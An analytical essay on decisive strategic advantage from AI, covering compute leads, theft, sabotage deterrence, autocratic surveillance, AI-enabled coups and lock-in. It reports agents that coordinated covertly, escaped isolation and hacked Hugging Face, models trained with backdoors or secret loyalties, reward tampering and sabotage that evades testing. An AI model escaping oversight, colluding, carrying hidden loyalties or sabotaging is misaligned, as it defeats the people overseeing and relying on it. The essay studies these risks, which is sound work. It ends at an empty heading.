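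RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) finds that a lead can compound even if AI never improves itself. Companies that deploy AI widely collect data that makes it better, and their profits pay for infrastructure that rivals can't afford. In the report's simulations, either technology spreads fast enough for the follower to catch up, or these feedback loops pass a threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. Countermeasures help the follower much more while the gap is still small, so it would have to act before anyone could be sure the lead would last.

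### The gaps in 2026

Leads among American companies are small and short-lived. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 points on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines benchmark results. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead with 58.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies. SiliconANGLE reported in September that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. These models are about 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. That gap looks more like the ordinary lead in the four-month example than a thousandfold one, though it can't be converted directly into months, and Lewis's objection to benchmark scales applies here too.

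Published scores can also fail to show the lead that matters most. A company that uses its best model for research before releasing it, as Anthropic did in the period METR investigated, may be further ahead than its rivals can tell. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that much of the knowledge about what new models can do is inside the companies that build them, so governments depend on those companies. An American lead might at first belong to one company, and the government might know little about it.

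The United States has a clearer advantage in chips. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the world's AI compute was there and that most frontier developers were American. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which planned to spend very heavily in 2026, are also American.

An advantage in chips lasts longer than one in ideas. A country with five times as many chips as its rival could run five times as many AI researchers with the same software. At tenfold growth a year, a fivefold lead equals more than eight months of progress. If the rival stole all the country's software, the country would still have five times as many chips.

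### Copying, theft and independent discovery

Rivals can learn a lot from what a company publishes or sells. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computation on a problem. Forethought says the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Developers can also train their own models on the answers of any AI system they can pay to use.

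During a software explosion, the leader could stop selling access to its models and stop publishing results. Rivals would then have to steal a model or make the same discoveries independently. A stolen model would go out of date quickly. If progress were ten times the old pace, a month-old copy would be behind the leader's current software by a factor of about 7. One successful theft could still undo most of a thousandfold lead, because the thief could use the copy to speed up its own research.

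A commenter on the forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* predicts that stealing secrets will get much harder once AI does all the research, because no employee will have secrets to sell and no human spy will be able to join the team. The commenter also thinks it won't be hard to stop the AI systems themselves from leaking. With a large enough head start, even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else, unless other countries attacked it or cut off its trade.

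The part about AI systems seems too confident. Chan and colleagues recount that in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board. They then got unauthorized internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A company whose agents can escape like this can't be sure of keeping its secrets.

### Can AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

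A country with nuclear weapons can threaten terrible retaliation even if its AI is years behind. To dominate that country by force, the leader in AI would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its weapons before they could be used, or intercept those it launched.

Better AI might help to find submarines and mobile launchers, but the leader would need to destroy them with extraordinary reliability. If a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. At 99.9% per launcher, it is about 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing at least one city.

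Luisa Rodriguez's summary of a podcast episode on AI and nuclear weapons adds that no government can test a first strike on its actual target. The guests, Sam and Nikita, doubt that any country could become nearly certain of success, and argue that even a 95% effective strike would leave the stakes unchanged. They consider a cyberattack the most plausible route to success. Leaders in a bunker 700 metres underground are safe from more accurate missiles, but they depend on digital networks to send orders to their forces.

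An AI system that was superhuman at hacking would be most dangerous there, because one flaw could affect many weapons at once, and the launchers in the example would then no longer fail independently. A nuclear power could prepare for this with simple communications that don't run through computers, or by giving commanders authority to launch if they lose contact, though that would make an accidental war more likely.

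Nuclear weapons also deter only what a government would risk its own destruction to prevent. They protect a country well against invasion, but much less against falling far behind a rival economically. A country whose rival was growing faster might never face a single event that seemed worth a nuclear war, and by the time its position was hopeless, the leading country might have reliable defences against nuclear attack.

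### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

Rivals that couldn't catch up might try to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this possibility.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state's rush for superintelligence threatens its rivals because the state could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if those fail, physical attacks on its data centres. If every state expects this, none should make an open bid for dominance. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction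 (MAIM). Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe it as an analogue of the mutually assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

Sabotage could make a large difference while the leader is accelerating. In the four-month example, an attack that stopped the leader's work for two months would reduce its final gap from a factor of about 2,000 to 46. An attack before the acceleration would reduce its lead by the same two months, but might start a war over a twofold advantage.

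*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that the threat isn't credible, that states have no clear threshold for carrying it out, and that relying on it would make conflict more likely. It recommends restraint, mutual assurances and resilience instead.

The threshold is a particular problem if progress comes from software. A state that retaliates after a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened, but under MAIM it has to attack first, based on what it thinks a rival's AI will soon be able to do. A software explosion could run on existing chips, so satellite images might show nothing new. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Rivals might then miss the real acceleration or attack on a false alarm.

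Even so, states may sabotage each other without any agreed doctrine. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theoretic study for RAND, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Adding wonder weapons and pre-emptive strikes makes the game less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the players also consider shared dangers, such as misaligned AI. These results depend on the payoffs Root assigns, so they show how the incentives could work but don't predict what governments will do.

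*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proposes making threats against AI projects more credible. In its scenario, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". Publishing the research would remove most leads in software, and the threat to destroy chips would deter anyone from trying to break away.

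### RAND's advice to the United States

RAND, an American policy research organization, has published several studies in 2026 on what the United States should do while nobody knows whether a decisive lead is possible. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes the broadest of them. It compares seven strategies:

- Dominance: the United States leads AI development and suppresses other countries' programmes.
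- Co-development: a consortium that includes China builds safe superintelligence together.
- Preparedness: countries coordinate informally, and the United States gets ready to absorb AI incidents.
- Moratorium: all countries accept a verifiable halt above set thresholds.
- Deterrence: the United States halts its own frontier work and is ready to destroy foreign programmes.
- Continuity of society: if everything else has failed, people build self-sustaining settlements hardened against AI.
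- Acceleration: the government relies on markets and competition to make AI safe.

The best choice depends on five unknowns, including whether any single actor can get a decisive lead. If one can, and the United States expects to keep it, acting alone may be sensible. If AI spreads too easily, no country can dictate terms to the rest. The other unknowns are how close the danger is, whether humans and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can cooperate on restraint, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme.

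RAND recommends "Freedom of Action", which means spending money now to keep as many of the seven strategies open as possible. This includes spending on AI safety, ways to verify agreements, better knowledge of foreign AI and compute, and emergency plans. Clark thinks the United States is mostly following the acceleration strategy, which he compares to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts or brakes.

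Keeping options open is sensible when so much is unknown, but some options will not stay open. A country that waits to find out whether a decisive lead is possible may find out only once someone else has that lead. Preparing for dominance could also make a moratorium harder to agree on, because a rival may not believe the preparations are only a precaution.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put more weight on surviving the transition to AGI than on winning it. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow AI progress. If an attack on American data centres would achieve little, rivals have less reason to attempt one. In RAND's September podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), they argue that seeing AI as a winner-takes-all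 race is dangerous because governments then act on fears about the future, which are easy to misread. Belief in a decisive lead could therefore start a war even if no such lead is possible.

Others at RAND doubt that the race has a finishing line. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a long contest in which the countries that use AI most widely do best. In *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, an interview on Homeland Security News Wire, RAND's Matan Chorev says he expects the United States and China to find it harder than they hope to turn AI into dominance, because they will still depend on other countries for resources, inputs and markets. He also expects both to pull further ahead of everyone else, since no emerging power has the necessary combination of chips, compute, capital, talent and energy.

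### Software alone, or chips and factories too

Chorev's point about dependence is much weaker if AI can improve through software alone. Davidson and colleagues compare who would control an intelligence explosion in three cases.

| What drives progress | Who controls it | Countries most likely to be involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
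| Software and better chip designs | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Lower |
| Software, chip designs and chip production | The same owners, the supply chain and much of heavy industry | United States and allies, China, Gulf states and many others | Lowest |

If software alone is enough to keep progress fast, the leader needs nothing from anyone else for months, and one country or even one company could pull very far ahead, as in the four-month example. The leader could also keep its work secret, which would make it harder for rivals to copy the work or time sabotage well.

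If progress also needs better chips, the leader has to wait for suppliers to make them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that at recent growth rates, chipmakers would take about 12 months to produce as many AI chips as already exist. Building new factories takes years. Suppliers could use that time to demand access to the AI in return for their machines, and rivals could use it to catch up. Mines, power stations and chip factories are also much easier for outsiders to see than a change in software.

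Progress might come in both forms, one after the other. In a scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible, a software explosion slows down after a thousandfold improvement, and further progress then depends on industrial growth. At ten times the old pace, the leader would reach that plateau in under four months. A follower that began the same explosion four months later would reach it about four months after the leader. The leader would have much better software for a few months, and then the gap would nearly close.

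A lead of a few months might be enough to disable a rival's computer networks or steal its secrets, and perhaps to sabotage its AI programme so that it never reached the plateau. It would probably not be enough to build a new army or outgrow the world economy, so the lead would be decisive only if its holder could win with software and the equipment it already had.

A slower, industrial takeoff would spread power more widely, but it would not necessarily favour democracies. Davidson and colleagues suggest that authoritarian countries might do better at that stage, because they can often approve and build factories faster and make their people save a larger share of their income.

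## What could an autocratic regime do with a decisive lead?

OpenAI did not explain in 2023 why it worried about an autocracy in particular. Any government with a decisive lead could impose its will on other countries, and democracies have abused much smaller advantages. But voters can remove an elected government, and judges and journalists can obstruct it. Autocrats have much less to fear from them, so the main check on their power is that other people have to carry out their orders.

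Those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check. If AI systems can fight, run ministries and do the work that pays for the state, a ruler no longer has to persuade, pay or frighten the people who used to do those jobs.

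Automating the work that funds the state matters as much as automating the fighting. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government funded by oil needs little from its citizens, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them, and AI could have the same effect in every country. Norway, the usual counterexample, stayed democratic after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions and its citizens' work was still valuable. Full automation would remove the value of that work.

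The check would probably weaken in stages. A regime with robot police might still need human engineers to run its power stations, and each of those engineers would have more leverage than a police officer has now. But the regime would have far fewer people to watch or bribe.

### Watching, policing and persuading

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of about 16 million, or one for every 180 people. Even with a huge network of informants as well, it could not follow everyone.

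Computers could come much closer to monitoring everyone. If people speak and write an average of 16,000 words a day, a country of 1.4 billion people produces about 30 trillion tokens a day. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model needs less computation to read a token than to generate one. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, a company of OpenAI's size would be able to process everything the country says and writes within about six months. The regime would also need microphones nearly everywhere, but most people already carry one in their phone.

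Finding the regime's opponents in all that text is harder. Suppose one person in 10,000 is organizing against the regime in a country of 1.4 billion, and the AI classifies 99% of people correctly. It would identify nearly all of the 140,000 organizers, but it would also flag 14 million innocent people, so only about 1% of its suspects would be organizers. The Stasi could not have investigated that many people, but AI investigators might be able to, and an autocrat may not care much about the innocent ones.

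The regime could then enforce its rules without relying on police officers, who might ignore an offence. An AI system could freeze a suspect's bank account, cancel a train ticket or send a drone within seconds of a forbidden remark. Consistently punishing every offence, even mildly, might deter people better than rare, severe punishments.

Persuasion takes a lot of labour today. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that people working for the Chinese government write about 448 million social media posts a year under false identities. They found that the posts mostly change the subject and rarely argue with critics. At 30 tokens a post, OpenAI's chips could produce that many in about two minutes. AI could also talk with each citizen individually and learn what persuades them, which no propaganda department has been able to do.

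People who know that the state is listening say what it wants to hear, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. This weakens surveillance, because the ruler learns less about what people think. Many East Europeans were surprised in 1989 by how many of their neighbours also hated the regime. A regime might use AI to get around this by tracking what people do when they think it doesn't matter, but nobody knows how well AI could infer opinions that people are trying to hide.

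### What facial recognition did in China

Most of these possibilities are still speculative, but there is good evidence on facial-recognition AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies whether this technology helps the Chinese authorities suppress unrest, and whether suppressing unrest helps the AI industry. It combines records of local unrest with data on police purchases of AI and the software that AI firms released. The data include 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

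When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy the most AI where they have the most trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though AI caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. When there is unrest somewhere in China, the weather elsewhere, such as thunder and rain, affects whether people there protest too. The researchers could therefore compare the effect of weather that usually favours unrest across prefectures whose police had already bought different amounts of AI.

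A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The same increase in AI and surveillance cameras combined reduced it by half, although cameras without AI did not reduce it. AI that other government departments had bought made no clear difference, which suggests that the result isn't just due to richer or better-run local governments buying more technology.

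A year after buying AI, police departments were also hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits did desk work instead of patrols. This is a small, early example of a state relying less on people who could refuse an order in the street.

The AI firms benefited too. Within two years of its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm released about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%, some of them for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe the relationship as mutually reinforcing, because AI strengthens the regime and the regime's demand for control leads firms to produce more AI.

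The figure of a quarter misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions of the analysis, though the result for AI and cameras together passes in all four. The records of unrest could also be misleading, because AI that helped officials hide protests would look the same in them as AI that prevented protests. But the pattern was similar for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably don't treat alike. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI, at least so far.

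Two other studies suggest the same. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu found that Chinese county governments arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods after they introduced digital surveillance, presumably because they no longer had to keep everyone content to prevent a revolt by a few. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright found that dictatorships that survived from 2000 to 2017 had used more digital repression on average than those that fell. This correlation may not be causal, since rich, stable regimes can also afford better technology.

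Current AI seems to help autocrats somewhat, and its effect on whether a regime survives is still unclear. A superintelligence could be much more useful to them, but we can't estimate its effect from the effects of facial recognition.

### What the regime could do abroad

A regime with superior hacking or weapons might not need to invade anyone. It could shut down a rival's electricity for a day and then present its demands. Or it could ask for one concession at a time, such as a trade agreement, a disputed island or the extradition of some exiles, each too small for the other country to go to war over.

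Economic dependence would work more slowly. If the regime had by far the best AI and sold access cheaply, other countries' hospitals, banks and ports might come to rely on it, and the regime could threaten to switch it off. Russia tried something similar with natural gas. It supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and cut most deliveries the following year. Europe found other suppliers and used less gas, which brought Russia's share down to about 15% by 2023. A country that depended on the only superintelligence would have no other supplier.

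The regime could also export its methods of control. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition firms. A foreign ruler whose police relied on imported AI would need fewer loyal supporters at home, but would depend on the supplier, which might be able to read everything the system collected.

An autocracy with a decisive lead would not necessarily use it this way, since some autocrats only want to be left alone. But even a cautious ruler might have a reason to act against free countries, because they offer the ruler's subjects a place to flee to and proof that people can live differently.

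### Could such a regime last indefinitely?

Outside influence is central to the economist Bryan Caplan's essay "The Totalitarian Threat", in the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In *What the Future Holds*, his highlights from the essay, he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's. Caplan asks whether this short duration was "inherent or accidental", because future totalitarians could learn from history if it was accidental.

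He thinks the main problem is succession. A regime that wants to last has to pass power to people who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it also has to let potential successors learn from them, or it will fall dangerously behind. What they see abroad demoralizes them, and one of them eventually becomes the reformer who lets the system end.

A decisive lead in superintelligence would remove this dilemma. The regime could cut its future leaders off from the outside world without falling behind, since its own AI would supply the new technology. Caplan also thinks that surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer-lived leaders could make totalitarianism stable, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. In a passage he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he suggests that a regime might use genetic testing to protect itself from sceptics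 instead of searching for sceptical thoughts. AI that had monitored a candidate for leadership since childhood might detect sceptics better than genetic tests would.

Caplan's historical argument rests on very few cases, and not all of them fit it. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without liberalizing, despite bordering a rich and free South Korea. This shows that totalitarian regimes don't always soften, but it also suggests that rivals and succession matter less than Caplan thinks.

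In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who were forced out by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16. AI soldiers and officials that can't join a plot would therefore guard against the largest of these dangers, and AI that identifies protesters against one of the smaller ones. These figures are for leaders, though, and a regime often survives the loss of its leader.

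| Usual cause of collapse | What AI could do about it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Screen possible heirs, or keep following a dead ruler's instructions | Heirs fight over who commands the AI |
| Defection | Replace soldiers and officials, and watch the rest | The few people who can change the AI's instructions become very powerful |
| Revolt | Find organizers early and control crowds without human police | People learn to hide what they think |
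| Outside rivals | Stay far enough ahead to disarm them | Rivals catch up, steal the AI or sabotage it |

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go much further than Caplan. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to keep a set of values in force for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument has three steps:

1. Digital storage can preserve a detailed description of almost any goal without errors. It could even preserve a whole mind, which later generations could consult about how to apply the goal in new situations.
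2. AI systems can run the institutions that pursue the goal. Unlike human officials, they don't age or die, and other AI systems can compare them with stored originals and reset any that have drifted.
3. If the institution starts out with overwhelming economic and military power, no outsider can overthrow it.

The first step is the strongest. Suppose a regime keeps ten copies of a record, each with a 1% chance of being lost in any given year, and replaces the lost ones annually. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20, or about 1 in 100 billion over a billion years. But this assumes the copies fail independently. An enemy who knew where they were, or a flaw in the software that maintained them, could destroy them all at once.

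The second step depends on the AI systems starting with the intended goal, and on that goal being clear. A ruler's wishes are usually vague and sometimes contradictory. Two AI systems that began as identical copies but had different experiences might disagree about whether loyalty to the founder means obeying his grandson. Comparing them with the original would not settle the question if the original had never considered it.

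To last 1,000 years, a regime would need a very low annual risk of collapse. If it has a 2% chance of falling each year, it will last 50 years on average, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 1 in 600 million. If AI halves the annual risk, that chance is still only about 1 in 23,000. If AI cuts the annual risk by 95%, to 0.1%, the chance rises to 37%. Better surveillance or more loyal soldiers alone would probably make a dictatorship last decades longer, which would be terrible for the people living under it, but to last 1,000 years it would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse.

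Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but he admits in *Weak point in "most important century"* that lock-in is one of the weakest parts of his case. He calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more careful, but it deals mainly with what would be technically possible and much less with what anyone is likely to do. For lock-in to happen, a ruler would also have to want to bind every future ruler, and possibly himself if he changed his mind.

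### Three ways to get there

In the most familiar scenario, an existing autocracy takes the lead. That autocracy is nearly always China, which has strong AI companies and a large security apparatus. It could overtake the United States by building faster or by stealing an American model at the right moment. The regime could abuse its lead without changing, because its security forces are already organized to keep one party in power.

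A leading democracy could also become an autocracy because of its lead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a head of government could do this. Many coups fail because too many people have to agree to them. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 5% chance of exposing it. A plot that requires 50 people has an 8% chance of staying secret, while one that requires three people and many obedient AI systems has an 86% chance. The leader might not need a plot. If the government replaced officials with AI systems built to obey whoever is in charge, the leader could use them to harass opponents and get around the courts, with nobody inside the government to resign or tell a journalist.

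A company or a small group inside one could also seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are especially worried about secret loyalties. An executive could instruct the AI systems that do the company's research to train the next model to serve him while appearing to serve its users. That model would help train its successors and pass the loyalty on. The government would buy the models for its ministries and armed forces, and one day they would stop obeying it.

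Parts of this already work in the laboratory. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But detection is possible. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave four teams a model with a concealed aim, and three found it. The fourth team could not see the model's inner workings or training data, so it had about the same access as an ordinary customer. A government that buys AI for its army should therefore insist on much more access.

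All three routes become easier if one group has exclusive access to the best AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends that developers give several independent groups access to powerful capabilities, train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. But each additional group with access is another place from which a foreign government could steal the model.

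### Who should hold the lead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead. He expects a dictator with superintelligence to have robotic police, AI that checks every citizen for dissent, and a military with no humans who could rebel. He argues that a comfortable lead also makes AI safer, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, can spend six months on safety without losing its lead.

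Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to other countries that supported it, until the remaining adversaries were better off joining than competing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he also worries about democracies and AI companies, including his own. He wants democracies to rule out using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda against their own people.

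The argument for a democratic lead assumes that a democracy would remain one after it had won. *AI-Enabled Coups* implies that any unchecked holder of the lead is dangerous, and people who share this view doubt that laws and elections would be enough once a government no longer needed its citizens' cooperation. But who holds the lead could still matter, because anyone trying to rule alone would have more obstacles to remove in a country with working courts, a free press and rival parties. A foreign autocracy also might not wait while democracies design better safeguards.

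A third group objects to the framing. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of imminent AGI makes AI's present course seem inevitable and essential to American global dominance, which tilts many debates about its effects in the companies' favour. OpenAI's warning about an autocratic regime could easily have this effect, since the claim that somebody worse will build AGI is convenient for a company that wants to build it first. That is a reason to scrutinise the warning, but the danger could be real even if companies profit from describing it.

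Made-up numbers help show what the first two groups disagree about. Suppose that without a race, a democracy has a 60% chance of getting the decisive lead and an autocracy has a 40% chance, and that a democracy with the lead has a 10% chance of becoming an autocracy. The total chance of an autocracy with a decisive lead is then 46%. If racing raises the democracy's chance of getting the lead to 80% and changes nothing else, the total falls to 28%. But if racing also concentrates power in a few hands and increases secrecy, and this raises the risk of the democracy becoming an autocracy from 10% to 40%, the total is 52%, which is worse than without a race. These numbers leave out the danger of misaligned AI, which a race could also increase.

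Chinese officials reject the idea that democracies should keep the lead. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It condemned only illegal collection and use of personal data, which leaves a government free to collect whatever its own laws allow. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have a similar fear, though Li was complaining about American restrictions.

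Some leading Chinese scientists are more concerned that nobody will control the AI. In March 2024, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University joined Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in signing a statement in Beijing on red lines for AI. One red line is that "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence," and the statement doesn't address which country should be ahead.

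### Would the superintelligence obey?

This scenario assumes that the regime can control its own superintelligence. If it can't, the AI's aims matter more than the ruler's, and the danger is misalignment, the other danger OpenAI names.

Nobody can be sure of this control today, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 showed. An autocracy might find it harder than other governments would. Officials who are afraid of their ruler hide bad news, and an engineer might not want to report that the leader's new AI had tried to deceive its testers. Secrecy would also keep out independent researchers who could find such problems. But an autocrat could order a dangerous project to stop without asking shareholders, and may be more afraid than an elected leader of anything that could challenge his rule.

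Since 2023, China's government has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidden content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. But making sure that a superintelligence in charge of the army stays loyal would be much harder than filtering a chatbot's answers.

Even a controllable AI might not obey every order. A developer could train it to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, which would make it useless to a would-be dictator unless he could retrain it. The scenario therefore requires an AI that reliably obeys one person, even when he orders it to help with a coup. Building one is possible, but it would take deliberate work, and the people doing it would have to hide it from everyone who might object.

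A ruler who replaces people with AI also removes the people who could have stopped the AI. A commenter on a forum post about the report *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who attempts such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotter has to trust the AI with the takeover and can't easily use humans to control it in the meantime. A cautious dictator might therefore keep some human soldiers and officials, which would leave part of the old check in place. The same commenter points out that if AI took over a country and then handed power to the person who had asked for it, this would be evidence that alignment was working.

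Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely this scenario is. It requires a decisive lead, a holder who escapes every check, and AI that obeys, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of the three. Caplan gives one of the few published estimates. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), he puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more at 5%. In his essay, he raises the chance to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall.

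He admits these are guesses, and he made them without today's AI in mind. But the gap between 0.1% and 25% fits his view that the existence of other countries is the best protection. That view also led him to warn that people who want to unite the world against some catastrophe should consider whether unification is the greater threat. His warning applies to a coalition of democracies with a permanent lead in AI as well as to a world government, though a coalition whose members can leave is less dangerous than a single state.

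## Why does the pace itself add to the risk, and would slowing down help?

Speed adds to the dangers of superintelligence because people have less time to notice a problem and fix it before a more capable system arrives. The dangers themselves come from what the system can do. A superintelligence that obeyed a dictator, or obeyed nobody, would be as dangerous in 2058 as in 2028.

Suppose there are warning signs that AI will soon be able to help design a dangerous virus, but effective compute must first grow another thousandfold, about the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A country needs four years from the warning to build the laboratories and vaccine factories to cope. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the AI arrives three years after the warning, and the country spends one year without a defence. If progress were ten times faster, an equally capable AI would arrive in less than four months,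 leaving the country without a defence for about three years and eight months.

### What AI can't hurry

Chan and colleagues also use viruses to explain how an intelligence explosion could outpace society. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture, ship and administer a vaccine. Computer security is more balanced because attackers and defenders both work at digital speed, though companies may still be slow to install fixes.

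Governments are slow too. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years. On Chan and colleagues' central estimates, software progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months, so an explosion could be well under way before the next election.

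People inside the companies would also struggle to keep up. In Forethought's simulation, a company replaces each researcher with 30 AIs that think 30 times as fast. If every former researcher became a reviewer, each would have to check 900 workdays of AI research in an eight-hour day, or one workday every 32 seconds. Reviewers could check a sample and have other AI systems read the rest, but Chan and colleagues warn that nobody can yet rely on AI for oversight and recent models have become harder to oversee. Reviewers who no longer did research would also gradually lose the expertise to recognise mistakes. A misaligned system could then corrupt the training of its successors without anyone noticing.

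Chan and colleagues also worry about checks on power. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can't restrain someone who can vastly outthink them. If one company's AI improved enough to do that within a few months and the company kept it secret, the others might not know that the company needed restraining.

They also give reasons for doubt. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Rivals might get the same technology soon enough to restrain the leader, and some advances might help defenders more than attackers. AI could also speed up safety research and help governments react.

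Whether safety research keeps up depends on which kinds of work AI speeds up most. AI has so far improved faster at work that is easy to check, and developers have no simple way to measure whether a model is honest, so AI may speed up capability research more than safety research.

### Why good behaviour in weak systems may not last

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could cause grievous harm, but did not explain how. The usual explanation is that developers can't write a goal directly into a large neural network, so they reward behaviour that scores well, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model that aims to help its users and one that aims only for a high score will act alike as long as helping is the best way to score. They will act differently once the second model can tamper with the scoring. Tests on a weaker version may not distinguish the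 two, because the weaker version could not tamper with the scoring.

A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well for that reason. Even if it doesn't, testing can miss a lot of sabotage. If testers watch a model do 10,000 tasks and see no sabotage, they can be 95% confident that it sabotages no more than about 3 tasks in 10,000. If each of the 20 million AI researchers that OpenAI's chips might run did one task a day, that rate would allow about 6,000 acts of sabotage daily. These figures hold only if the tests resemble the real work.

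OpenAI planned to learn from weaker systems, so that people would not have only "one shot to get it right". It also wanted new alignment techniques as models improved, and tests to show when the old techniques were failing.

This plan needs time between one system and the next. Suppose researchers take six months to understand a failure and confirm a fix. At the past decade's pace, effective compute grows about threefold in that time, so the fix may well still work on the newest model. At twice the pace, effective compute grows tenfold, and at ten times the pace, it grows 100,000-fold. That last case would be like applying lessons from GPT-3 to a model well beyond GPT-4. The plan fails altogether if a problem first appears in a system that can stop people from correcting it.

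### What happened at Hugging Face

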